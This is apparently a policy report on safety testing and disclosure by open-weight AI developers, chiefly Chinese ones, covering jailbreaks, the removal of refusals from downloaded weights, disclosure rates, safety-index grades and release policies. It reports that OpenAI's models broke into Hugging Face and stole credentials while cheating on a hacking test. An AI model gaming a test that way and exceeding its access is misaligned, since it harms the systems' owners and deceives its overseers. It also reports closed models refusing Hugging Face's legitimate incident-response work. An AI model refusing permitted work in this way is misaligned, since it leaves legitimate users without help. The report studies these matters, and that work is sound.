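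The government has also considered restrictions. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as a ban on public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. Cheung and Wang report that officials also suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences. A concern for keeping valuable technology in China could lead to the same ban as a concern about bioweapons, but not necessarily to the same tests.

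Beijing also has strong reasons to keep releases open. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights make up for China's shortage of computing power by letting developers around the world improve the models, and that they help Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware. Open weights also let Chinese government bodies, banks and the military run models offline on classified data. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, gave a commercial reason, saying that American customers "just don't accept your API" from a Chinese company.

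So far Chinese policy has mostly favored openness. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider their risks unacceptable. The tiers were still a proposal when Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026. China introduced new export controls on AI that autumn, but in October Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad's *AI Safety in China* (2026) judged that these did not mean the end of open weights.

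A tiered system would make dangerous-capability evaluations much harder to avoid, since officials would need to know what a model can do before assigning it to a tier. CNAS warns that without reliable measurements officials will misclassify some models, and that a model released because of a poorly set threshold will spread worldwide. Tiers would therefore bring Chinese practice closer to the testing that Western developers describe in their frameworks, even if only a ministry saw the results.

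### Tests that developers do not publish

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, provides some evidence that Chinese developers' safety testing happens out of public view. In July 2025 it released safety results for 15 models that write code, nine of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

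CAICT also found that attacks designed to draw out harmful content raised one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output by 200%. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 wrote out before answering.

Chinese institutions test Chinese models and publish bad results. This supports the argument that a thin model card is a poor guide to how much testing a model has had. But Ding notes that CAICT leaves most names out of its reports, so a company choosing between Qwen and GLM can learn that some models did badly without learning which ones. Testing by a think tank also doesn't show what the developers tested before release.

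China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, according to Ding's summary of an interview Zhang Linghan gave to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. The rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Zhang directs an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law and knows the system well. Her account weakens the idea that filing involves thorough but unpublished tests for severe risks. Some companies may run such tests anyway, but outsiders can't assume so from the rules.

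Two Chinese organisations, Concordia AI and the state-backed research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory, also published a framework in 2025 that covers the gap, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* describes it as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models. The framework sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and lower "yellow lines" that give early warning, much like the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

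The laboratory then tested more than 20 models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It found that no model had crossed a red line, but could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. This testing weakens the argument that severe-risk testing is a Western concern that doesn't suit China. However, the framework is voluntary, and a developer can complete its filing without adopting it.

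### What the developers publish themselves

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 deals almost entirely with the model's design, training and performance. It includes a safety score from RewardBench, but that test measures how well a model judges which of two answers is better, so a high score doesn't show that the model would refuse a dangerous request. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 also concentrates on performance, and the company described its guard models in a separate paper.

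Moonshot and Z.ai included some safety tests in their reports that year. Moonshot used Promptfoo, an automated tool, to send harmful requests to Kimi K2, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Qwen3. Some requests were plain, while others came in coded text or in conversations that escalated gradually. Z.ai tested GLM-4.5 on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects such as ethics, illegal activity, mental health and privacy. A model can choose the correct answer in an exam and still comply with a harmful request, so Moonshot's method reveals more about behaviour. Neither test measures how much a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

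DeepSeek published the fullest early account. It released R1's weights in January 2025 and followed in September with a long safety supplement to its *Nature* paper on the model. DeepSeek ran R1 through public safety tests and 1,120 of its own questions in Chinese and English. It also tested the model in about 50 languages and against jailbreaks, and compared the results with those of other companies' models. It repeated some tests with the filter from its own service switched on. The filter checks conversations for risky keywords and sends any matches to DeepSeek-V3, which reviews the exchange to determine whether to withdraw the answer.

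DeepSeek rated R1 without its filter as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and R1 with the filter as considerably safer. Jailbreaks raised the rate of harmful answers in every model tested, and R1 was among the most vulnerable. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1's reasoning ability could make a plan for building explosives more workable, and that further training could undo its safeguards. It advised companies that run the weights themselves to add a similar filter.

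The supplement to the *Nature* paper on R1 has evidence for both sides. It shows that DeepSeek had a filter that its first report on R1 did not describe, as defenders of Chinese developers would expect. But it also shows why publication matters for open weights, because people who downloaded R1 in January needed to know that it was much less safe without the filter and did not find out for eight months. DeepSeek added material on safety after comments from *Nature*'s reviewers, so it is unclear how many of the tests it had run before release. It also measured how often R1 gave harmful answers but did not train a worst-case version of the model, whereas OpenAI had trained one of gpt-oss the month before the *Nature* paper appeared.

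By late 2026 Chinese developers were publishing more about severe risks. Moonshot reported its exploit tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro, and on 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will separately approve a model's online service and the publication of its weights, so it may host a model without releasing the weights if it considers their release unsafe. DeepSeek refers to the red lines in the second version of the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

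DeepSeek will decide whether to publish each model's weights by comparing the model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models. OpenAI used a similar comparison for gpt-oss, and its researchers' warning about a series of small steps also applies to DeepSeek's approach.

The policy only summarizes what DeepSeek intends to do, and no release has yet tested it. But it weakens the claim that Western-style documents are the wrong standard for judging Chinese companies. DeepSeek answers to the same regulator as its Chinese competitors and has still published a policy on severe risks, with a separate decision about open weights. A Chinese developer that publishes nothing similar can't easily cite the filing system as the reason.

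## The case that the developer's safeguards matter little once weights are public

DeepSeek plans to approve a model's weights separately from its online service because the service's filters don't protect anyone who downloads the model. Some observers go further and argue that if users can also remove the refusals trained into the weights, a careful developer and a careless one give a determined user much the same thing. How capable the models are, and whether Z.ai or OpenAI should publish the weights at all, would then matter more than which company trains its models to refuse more reliably.

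### The argument and its weak point

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals and run the model without filters.
2. This costs little and leaves the model about as capable as before.
3. The people most likely to cause severe harm are willing and able to do it, or can get an altered copy from someone else.
4. Nothing else a careful developer does changes what those people end up with.

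Hardly anyone disputes that users can remove the safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly warned when reporting its tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist jailbreaks.

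There is also strong evidence that altering an open-weight model can be cheap, including the work of Wallace and colleagues on gpt-oss and the $4,400 alteration of Z.ai's model that the House chairmen described. Using such a model can be cheap too. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated corporate network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But V4-Pro also got less far into the network, so its low cost per attempt doesn't necessarily mean a successful attack would be cheap.

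It is harder to establish that dangerous people will go to this trouble, partly because they have alternatives. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A criminal might find it easier to use one of these jailbreaks than to rent machines for an open-weight model. However, a closed model's developer can fix a jailbreak after learning of it, while someone with an altered copy of an open-weight model can keep using that copy indefinitely.

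The argument's weakest premise is that nothing the developer does besides training the model to refuse makes a difference. Constantin reported that Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and OpenAI did worst-case testing of gpt-oss. Neither measure depends on the model still refusing harmful requests after people download it.

The argument therefore gives good reason to distrust refusal rates as evidence of how safe a model is when people are determined to misuse it. It also makes dangerous-capability evaluations more important, because the decision that matters most is whether to release the weights. A missing capability test is then more worrying than a low refusal rate, whether the model is Chinese or American.

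### Three kinds of user

How much the developer's other work matters depends on who is using the model. Most people use models without altering them, as when a student asks a chatbot for help with an essay or a shop builds a customer service agent on Qwen. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

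Ordinary users have no reason to remove the safeguards and often benefit from them. If someone in despair asks a chatbot about suicide, the answer depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. Training also helps determine whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted on a web page, and the attacker can't retrain the user's copy of the model. A model from a careful developer can therefore be much safer for ordinary users than one from a careless developer.

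Safety also depends on the company that builds the product. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model", such as the permissions an agent receives and whether it runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A shop that lets its agent issue refunds without approval creates a risk that the model's developer can't remove.

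A **casual misuser** asks a model for harmful help but doesn't modify it. This person might want to break into a former partner's email and know nothing about retraining models. Refusals can stop such a person, and developers differ widely in how well they train their models to refuse. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks on hacking or on areas of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking benchmark with it. Opus is a closed model, so this comparison doesn't show that Western open-weight models would do as well.

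Refusals can also look stronger than they are. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report for FAR.AI that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its refusals. The low figure fairly represents what happens when someone asks once and gives up, but it understates what a more persistent person could get, even without retraining the model.

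Casual misusers may also benefit, because one skilled person can remove a model's refusals and share the modified copy, as happened with Amazon's Ergo. Few people can run a model that size at home, but in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects illicit services to sell access to open-weight models, much as criminals already sell malware and stolen passwords. Customers would need no technical skill, but they would have to find a seller and trust a criminal with their money, so a refusal from an ordinary chatbot might still deter people acting on impulse.

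A skilled misuser can modify the model, so its refusals are a minor obstacle and its abilities matter much more. Someone who is good at retraining models may know very little about the harm they want to cause. For example, a programmer who removed a model's refusals might not know how to grow a virus, and would then depend on the model for help when a laboratory procedure failed. OpenAI's biology tests of the altered gpt-oss are useful for judging this case, because a model that can't find the mistake in a procedure still won't be able to after its refusals are removed.

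### Whether to publish, and when

If skilled misusers are limited by a model's capability rather than its safeguards, developers can protect against them by withholding the weights or delaying their release. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It described this gap as time for people with access to the best closed models to strengthen their defences.

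Anthropic tried to use that time with Mythos Preview by giving the model to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the model behind the House chairmen's warning about cyberattacks, came out about five months after Anthropic's announcement. Restricting access gave defenders a head start, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix.

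The gap has since stayed about the same while the models on both sides have become more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reported that Moonshot's model matched Anthropic's on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro five months later, in November.

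Some observers think restrictions are futile. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open models had made the dispute about who should have access to Anthropic's model moot. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from obtaining similar capabilities.

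That is a strong objection to expecting one country's restrictions to work permanently, but a weaker one to using them for delay, because Project Glasswing achieved something before GLM-5.3 appeared. It also assumes that an equally capable open-weight model is available or soon will be. A developer whose model is well behind the leaders can reasonably claim this, but Moonshot could not easily claim it for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the open-weight models in Raschka's comparison. Moonshot instead compared its model with closed ones, which may have similar abilities but don't give criminals the same access, because their developers can still filter requests and suspend accounts.

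### How open models help defenders

Withholding weights also disadvantages people defending computer systems. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several of the company's internal computer clusters. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

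Hugging Face's security team wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant giving them large amounts of real attack code. The commercial models it tried first, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company complained that the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials and attack data inside the company, which would not have been possible with a closed model on its developer's servers, even a more permissive one.

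Hugging Face used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 from the American company NVIDIA, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, concluded that American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily.

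Hugging Face itself cautioned that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and check it before an emergency. Days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack while trying to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and switched off the filters it uses in its public products. The attack therefore shows what capable models can do without safeguards, but it isn't an example of criminals using open weights.

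Closed developers respond by giving trusted defenders special access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the attack. Such programmes can work well for an established security team that applies in advance, but they help less during an attack if the team has not been approved. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get access than those who study defence.

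GLM-5.2 handled attack code without refusing, which helped Hugging Face but worried SaferAI. Defenders don't necessarily need developers to leave refusals out. A skilled security team can adapt an open-weight model that refuses too much, just as a skilled attacker can, provided it does so before an emergency. Training a model to refuse could therefore discourage casual misusers without permanently blocking well-prepared defenders. The refusals would still hinder small organisations without that expertise.

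Technology companies made a broader case for openness in a letter dated 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft led the effort, and 235 companies had signed by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). They included NVIDIA, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Google and Meta also signed.

The signatories accept that a developer loses control of its weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose prohibition, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that openness lets many researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards, while a few closed models would become single points of failure. Many of the companies would profit from wider use of open models, but that doesn't invalidate their argument about defence.

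The signatories' comparison with open-source software has a limit. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used program, its maintainers can publish a fix, and users who want protection will install it, but someone misusing a model has no reason to install a safer version. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", an approach that would work better for a product a company can withdraw than for published weights.

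Anthropic did not sign. Willison reports that in a separate statement three days later, it warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. OpenAI signed but limits its cyber capabilities to vetted defenders. Its president, Greg Brockman, warned that an upcoming open-weight model seemed likely to speed up threats significantly, and linked to GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

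SaferAI's Henry Papadatos objects that the same model does not help attackers and defenders equally. Delangue had argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A hospital may have to test an update on medical equipment and find a time to switch it off, while the gang only needs to find one hospital that hasn't finished updating. Hugging Face had security engineers who could run a large model during an attack, so its success is weak evidence of how an ordinary hospital would cope.

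The defensive case also applies mainly to software. A model that finds a flaw in a program can often help fix it, and the fix can reach millions of computers. If a model helped someone create a dangerous pathogen, giving the same model to doctors would not provide a vaccine within days. Openly releasing a model might therefore be unacceptable because of its biological abilities, even if its hacking abilities alone would not make the release indefensible.

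## How large the gap in published safety results is

Outsiders cannot judge whether a model's biological or hacking abilities make its release unacceptable unless someone tests for those abilities and publishes the results. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported that Chinese developers seldom publish safety results of any kind.

### What SemiAnalysis counted

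SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to the specific model for only 31 releases (3.6%), and just 9 (1.1%) had a result available at or before launch.

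SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. Another 13 apparently came with some safety information but no safety result for the model itself. A general statement about a company's precautions would fall into this group.

The timing matters more for open weights than for closed models, because a developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

Start-ups published safety results more often than large companies. SemiAnalysis found results for 20 of the start-ups' 317 releases (6.3%) and 11 of the large companies' 540 (2.0%). Large companies have more staff and money, so this is some evidence against a lack of either being the reason developers don't publish. But part of the difference may come from how SemiAnalysis counted.

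### Why the count gives a level and not a gap

SemiAnalysis counted each size and each dated version of a model as a separate release. A company that publishes a model family in eight sizes, with two versions of each, therefore has 16 releases. If it publishes thorough safety tests for only one version of the largest model, it scores 1 out of 16, or about 6%. A competitor that releases a single model and publishes one brief safety test scores 100%. Alibaba publishes Qwen in many sizes, so this method probably lowers its score more than that of a start-up with a few large models.

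The method may be too strict for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a developer can reasonably test its largest model and assume that the smaller ones are no more capable. OpenAI did this when it built a worst-case version of gpt-oss-120b but not of gpt-oss-20b. The method is more appropriate for tests of refusals, which depend less predictably on model size. The smaller gpt-oss model did worse than the larger one on requests about illegal or violent acts, so a company that runs it needs separate safeguard results for it.

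The period the count covers also lowers the rate. In 2021 chatbots were not yet a mass product and models could do far less harm, so a missing safety test matters less for a model from that year than for one from 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for which Moonshot published its exploit test, came out after the count ended.

Even on the generous assumption that each of the 31 results covers a family of ten releases, they would cover only 310 models, or 36% of the total. Chinese developers would still usually publish nothing about a particular model's safety. However, China Economic Review notes that companies could have tested privately, and the filing system gives them a reason to send some results to officials instead of the public.

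The figures don't show how far Chinese developers trail Western ones, because nobody has counted Western releases by the same method. OpenAI would probably do well on its open models, since it has released few of them and covered both sizes of gpt-oss in one card. Google, Meta and NVIDIA also publish families of related models, and would score lower for the same reason as Alibaba. SemiAnalysis's count is compatible with a Western rate of 5%, which would make the gap trivial, or 60%, which would make it very large.

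### Grades for companies on both sides

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades Chinese and Western companies on the same scale. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. A company's overall score is the average of its domain scores, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

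The table shows the overall grades from the last two editions and the July 2026 grades in the three domains most relevant to published tests and model behaviour.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | B- | C |
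| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F | D | C- |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Not included | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) described a clear divide between the top three companies and the rest. The lower group included the American companies Meta and xAI as well as Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. By July, Meta had risen slightly above that group and xAI had fallen within it. The French company Mistral, which publishes many of its models as open weights, entered the index in last place.

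In the July scores, the top three companies average 2.32, the other three Western companies 0.77, and the three Chinese companies 0.74. The difference between the last two groups is too small to mean anything, because a panel awards the grades by judgement. The index is therefore evidence of a large gap between three leading American developers and the rest of the industry, but of hardly any gap between the other Western companies and the Chinese ones.

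The top three companies earned their grades mainly with closed models. The experts assessed risk testing on each company's current flagship, so OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment reflects its testing of the models behind ChatGPT more than its testing of gpt-oss. Someone choosing between downloadable models can't assume that a company applied the same care to its open models as to its closed ones.

### What the grades measure

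Risk assessment is the domain closest to what SemiAnalysis counted. The experts looked for dangerous-capability evaluations, an account of how hard the company had tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure whether a model helps people do better at a potentially harmful task. They also looked for independent reviews of the company's tests, access for external testers before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.

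All three Chinese companies received an F in this domain, while Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-. These grades are the index's best evidence that Western developers, even those with poor overall grades, publish more about severe risks than Chinese developers do. Mistral is the exception, as it also received an F.

The order partly reverses in the current harms category, where Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C- and Meta received a D-. The Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with doing better on safety benchmarks than expected. Meta had a better grade than both companies for risk assessment, so published testing does not appear to be a reliable guide to how models behave.

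The current harms score combines benchmark results with a company's record on privacy, watermarking, serious incidents and military work, so it doesn't measure model behaviour alone. Meta is among the companies that dropped earlier bans on military uses, which may have lowered its score without making its chatbot any more likely to answer a dangerous question. The experts also considered whether a company prevents customers from disabling safeguards through fine-tuning, which favours closed models regardless of how good the developer's other work is.

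The information sharing score has a different problem, because it rewards taking part in particular schemes. A company can earn credit by reporting to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, signing the European Union's code of practice, or endorsing an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence for now. China is not in the G7, and a company can refuse to endorse the statement and still publish every safety result it has. Answering the institute's survey also counts. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to respond. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also responded, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. Not answering could lose a company credit for taking part and also hurt it in the other domains, where the experts would have less evidence.

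The institute gave the experts a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain to reduce any bias. In its comments on Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, it attributes their ratings largely to that regulation and not to "independent safety leadership". The Chinese companies' low scores therefore include some allowance for the rules they work under.

Grades for openness can also change quickly. In December 2025 Meta received a D- for information sharing, below all three Chinese companies, but by July it had overtaken them. Over the same period, the institute added two indicators and the panel gained a member, so small changes in overall grades don't necessarily reflect changes in conduct.

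The institute acknowledges the more basic limit that companies control most of the evidence. When a company publishes little, the experts struggle to tell poor safety work from poor communication, and they can't independently verify what it does publish. The index therefore can't show whether Chinese companies run thorough tests that they don't publish. It also omits Moonshot, MiniMax, Amazon and NVIDIA.

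### A policy is not a result

The July edition criticised all three Chinese companies for having no published safety framework. DeepSeek addressed this on 3 December 2026 by publishing a summary of its policy on systemic risk. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists the four areas the policy covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

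According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek will test every model it intends to publish in all four areas without the safeguards of its online service. It will then place the model in one of three tiers for each area:

- **L1:** the model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights once the model passes the relevant safety evaluations.
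- **L2:** the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but is behind the leading models available only through controlled services. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to the company's red lines, apply strict mitigations and obtain approval.
- **L3:** the model matches or beats those leading models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if its evaluations show a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

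A DeepSeek ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the weights of any model in L2 or L3. Its members come from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. DeepSeek would therefore judge its own model, much as OpenAI's advisory group judged gpt-oss.

If DeepSeek follows this policy, its practice should improve, and the experts will have a framework to grade in the next edition of the index. SemiAnalysis's rate might not change, because the record of the L3 decision that 刘 describes is internal. DeepSeek could test every future model carefully without publishing any scores, which would add nothing to the 31 releases with published results.

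### Transparency about more than safety

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, covers a wider range of disclosures. It has 100 indicators of what a company reveals about how it built a model (including the data, labour and computing power), about the model itself, and about its distribution and use. Only a small part of the index concerns safety tests. A company can gain points by describing its data suppliers or energy use, so a high score doesn't mean that it tested whether its model could help with biological weapons.

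In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The indicators and the group of companies had changed, so the drop overstates how much more secretive individual companies became. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, scored highest with 95. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Alibaba and DeepSeek, both scored for the first time, fell in between.

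The highest and lowest scorers were all American, so a customer couldn't tell from a model's American origin whether its developer was the most transparent company in the index or one of the two least transparent. IBM's case also suggests that a company can publish weights and still document them well.

### Open releases compared

Individual releases allow a closer comparison than company grades because they separate open models from closed ones. The table compares Chinese and Western open releases from the same year. "Severe capabilities" refers to tests of whether a model could substantially help someone cause grave harm, and "safeguards" refers to tests of whether it refuses to give that help.

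| Release | Severe capabilities | Safeguards | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | | | |
| DeepSeek R1 | No worst-case version | Harmful requests in about 50 languages, with jailbreaks, and with and without a filter | Eight months after the weights |
| Alibaba Qwen3 | Technical report concentrates on performance | Guard models described in a separate paper | Technical report in the same year |
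| Moonshot Kimi K2 | None | Automated harmful requests, compared with other Chinese models | Technical report in the same year |
| Z.ai GLM-4.5 | None | Multiple-choice safety exam | Technical report in the same year |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | Biology, hacking and self-improvement, with altered versions for the first two | Forbidden requests, jailbreaks and attempts to override a host's instructions | With the weights |
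| **2026** | | | |
| Meta Muse Spark Open | Meta's finding that the model met its release thresholds | Detailed safety results in the card | Card with the weights, fuller report promised |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | Exploit-writing test, compared with its predecessor and a DeepSeek model | Outside test by FAR.AI | Moonshot ran its test before publishing the weights |

The gap was large in 2025. OpenAI published more about severe risks than the four Chinese developers combined, and early enough for people to consider the results before downloading the model. DeepSeek's safeguard tests were also extensive and covered more languages than most companies test, but the results came far too late for early users of R1.

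The gap was smaller in 2026. Moonshot measured a dangerous ability and reported an unfavorable result. However, it tested only one kind of harm, and good results on hacking would not show that a model is safe in biology. Meta's finding that its model met the company's own thresholds is less useful to outsiders than the scores behind it.

Seven releases are too few to establish a general rate for either side. gpt-oss is the best-documented Western example, and other Western companies may not meet its standard. Amazon's launch scores and licence for Ergo, for example, would not fill any cell in the table. The Chinese examples are also better documented than average, since SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for about 95% of the releases it counted.

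### What model cards leave out for later users

Even when a developer has a full row in that table, many users may be poorly informed, because a model card describes the model as released and people often run modified versions. For example, after its break-in, Hugging Face used a copy of GLM-5.2 that NVIDIA had compressed, and Anysphere had altered one of Moonshot's models. The original developers' test results might not have applied to these versions.

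Ordinary fine-tuning causes the same difficulty, since even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals. A shop that trains Qwen on its past conversations with customers would benefit from knowing how much the compliance rate usually rises afterwards. A developer could find out by fine-tuning its model on several everyday datasets and repeating its safeguard tests each time. This would be much cheaper than building a worst-case version and would help the far larger number of users who mean no harm.

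Later users also need to know the conditions of each test, including whether the developer used a filter or gave the model standing instructions to be careful, and which languages the test covered. A company in Nigeria, for example, can't rely on tests run only in English and Chinese.

Some omissions mainly affect researchers. Casper and colleagues, for example, complain that figures on filtered training data are missing. Without them, the next developer can't tell whether filtering failed or whether the previous one filtered too little.

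Developers have reason not to publish everything, since a precise account of how to remove a model's refusals would help attackers. A developer also cannot test every modified copy of its model, but it could publish its safeguard questions and scoring method so that companies can repeat the tests on the versions they run. Developers could then train future models on the published questions, so the developer would need to keep some private and replace the public ones from time to time. Detailed questions about making pathogens would all have to stay private. Companies that modify a model would still depend on its developer, or on an outside laboratory with its own questions, to test for that danger.

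## Whether safety pledges and laws bind the developers

Companies that build on an open-weight model rely on its developer to test for the worst dangers, so it matters whether anything requires the developer to do it. Outside China, there were at first only voluntary pledges. California and the European Union have since turned parts of those pledges into law. These laws reach some Chinese developers more easily than others, and none sets a fixed limit on how dangerous a published model may be.

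### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and one Chinese company, Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, wrote of the "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety" in a statement for the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Singer reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the organisers had also approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

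The central promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to four main steps:

1. Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come.
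3. Explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

The companies also promised to assign staff and money to this work and to tell the public how they were carrying it out. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but should still share them with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Z.ai could therefore send detailed test results only to Chinese officials, but it would break its promise if it sent them its framework and published nothing.

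Each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can penalise one that misses the deadline. The commitments also cover only "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. A company well behind the leaders could argue that it had nothing to assess. Z.ai would find that argument hard to defend since GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability an American developer compared with that of Mythos Preview.

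The signatories made no specific promise about open weights, which appear in the text only as something to protect before release. But the text does require companies to consider how well their safeguards would work against foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that people will remove a downloaded model's refusals. A developer that took the promise seriously would have to test its model with the refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

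### Who published a framework

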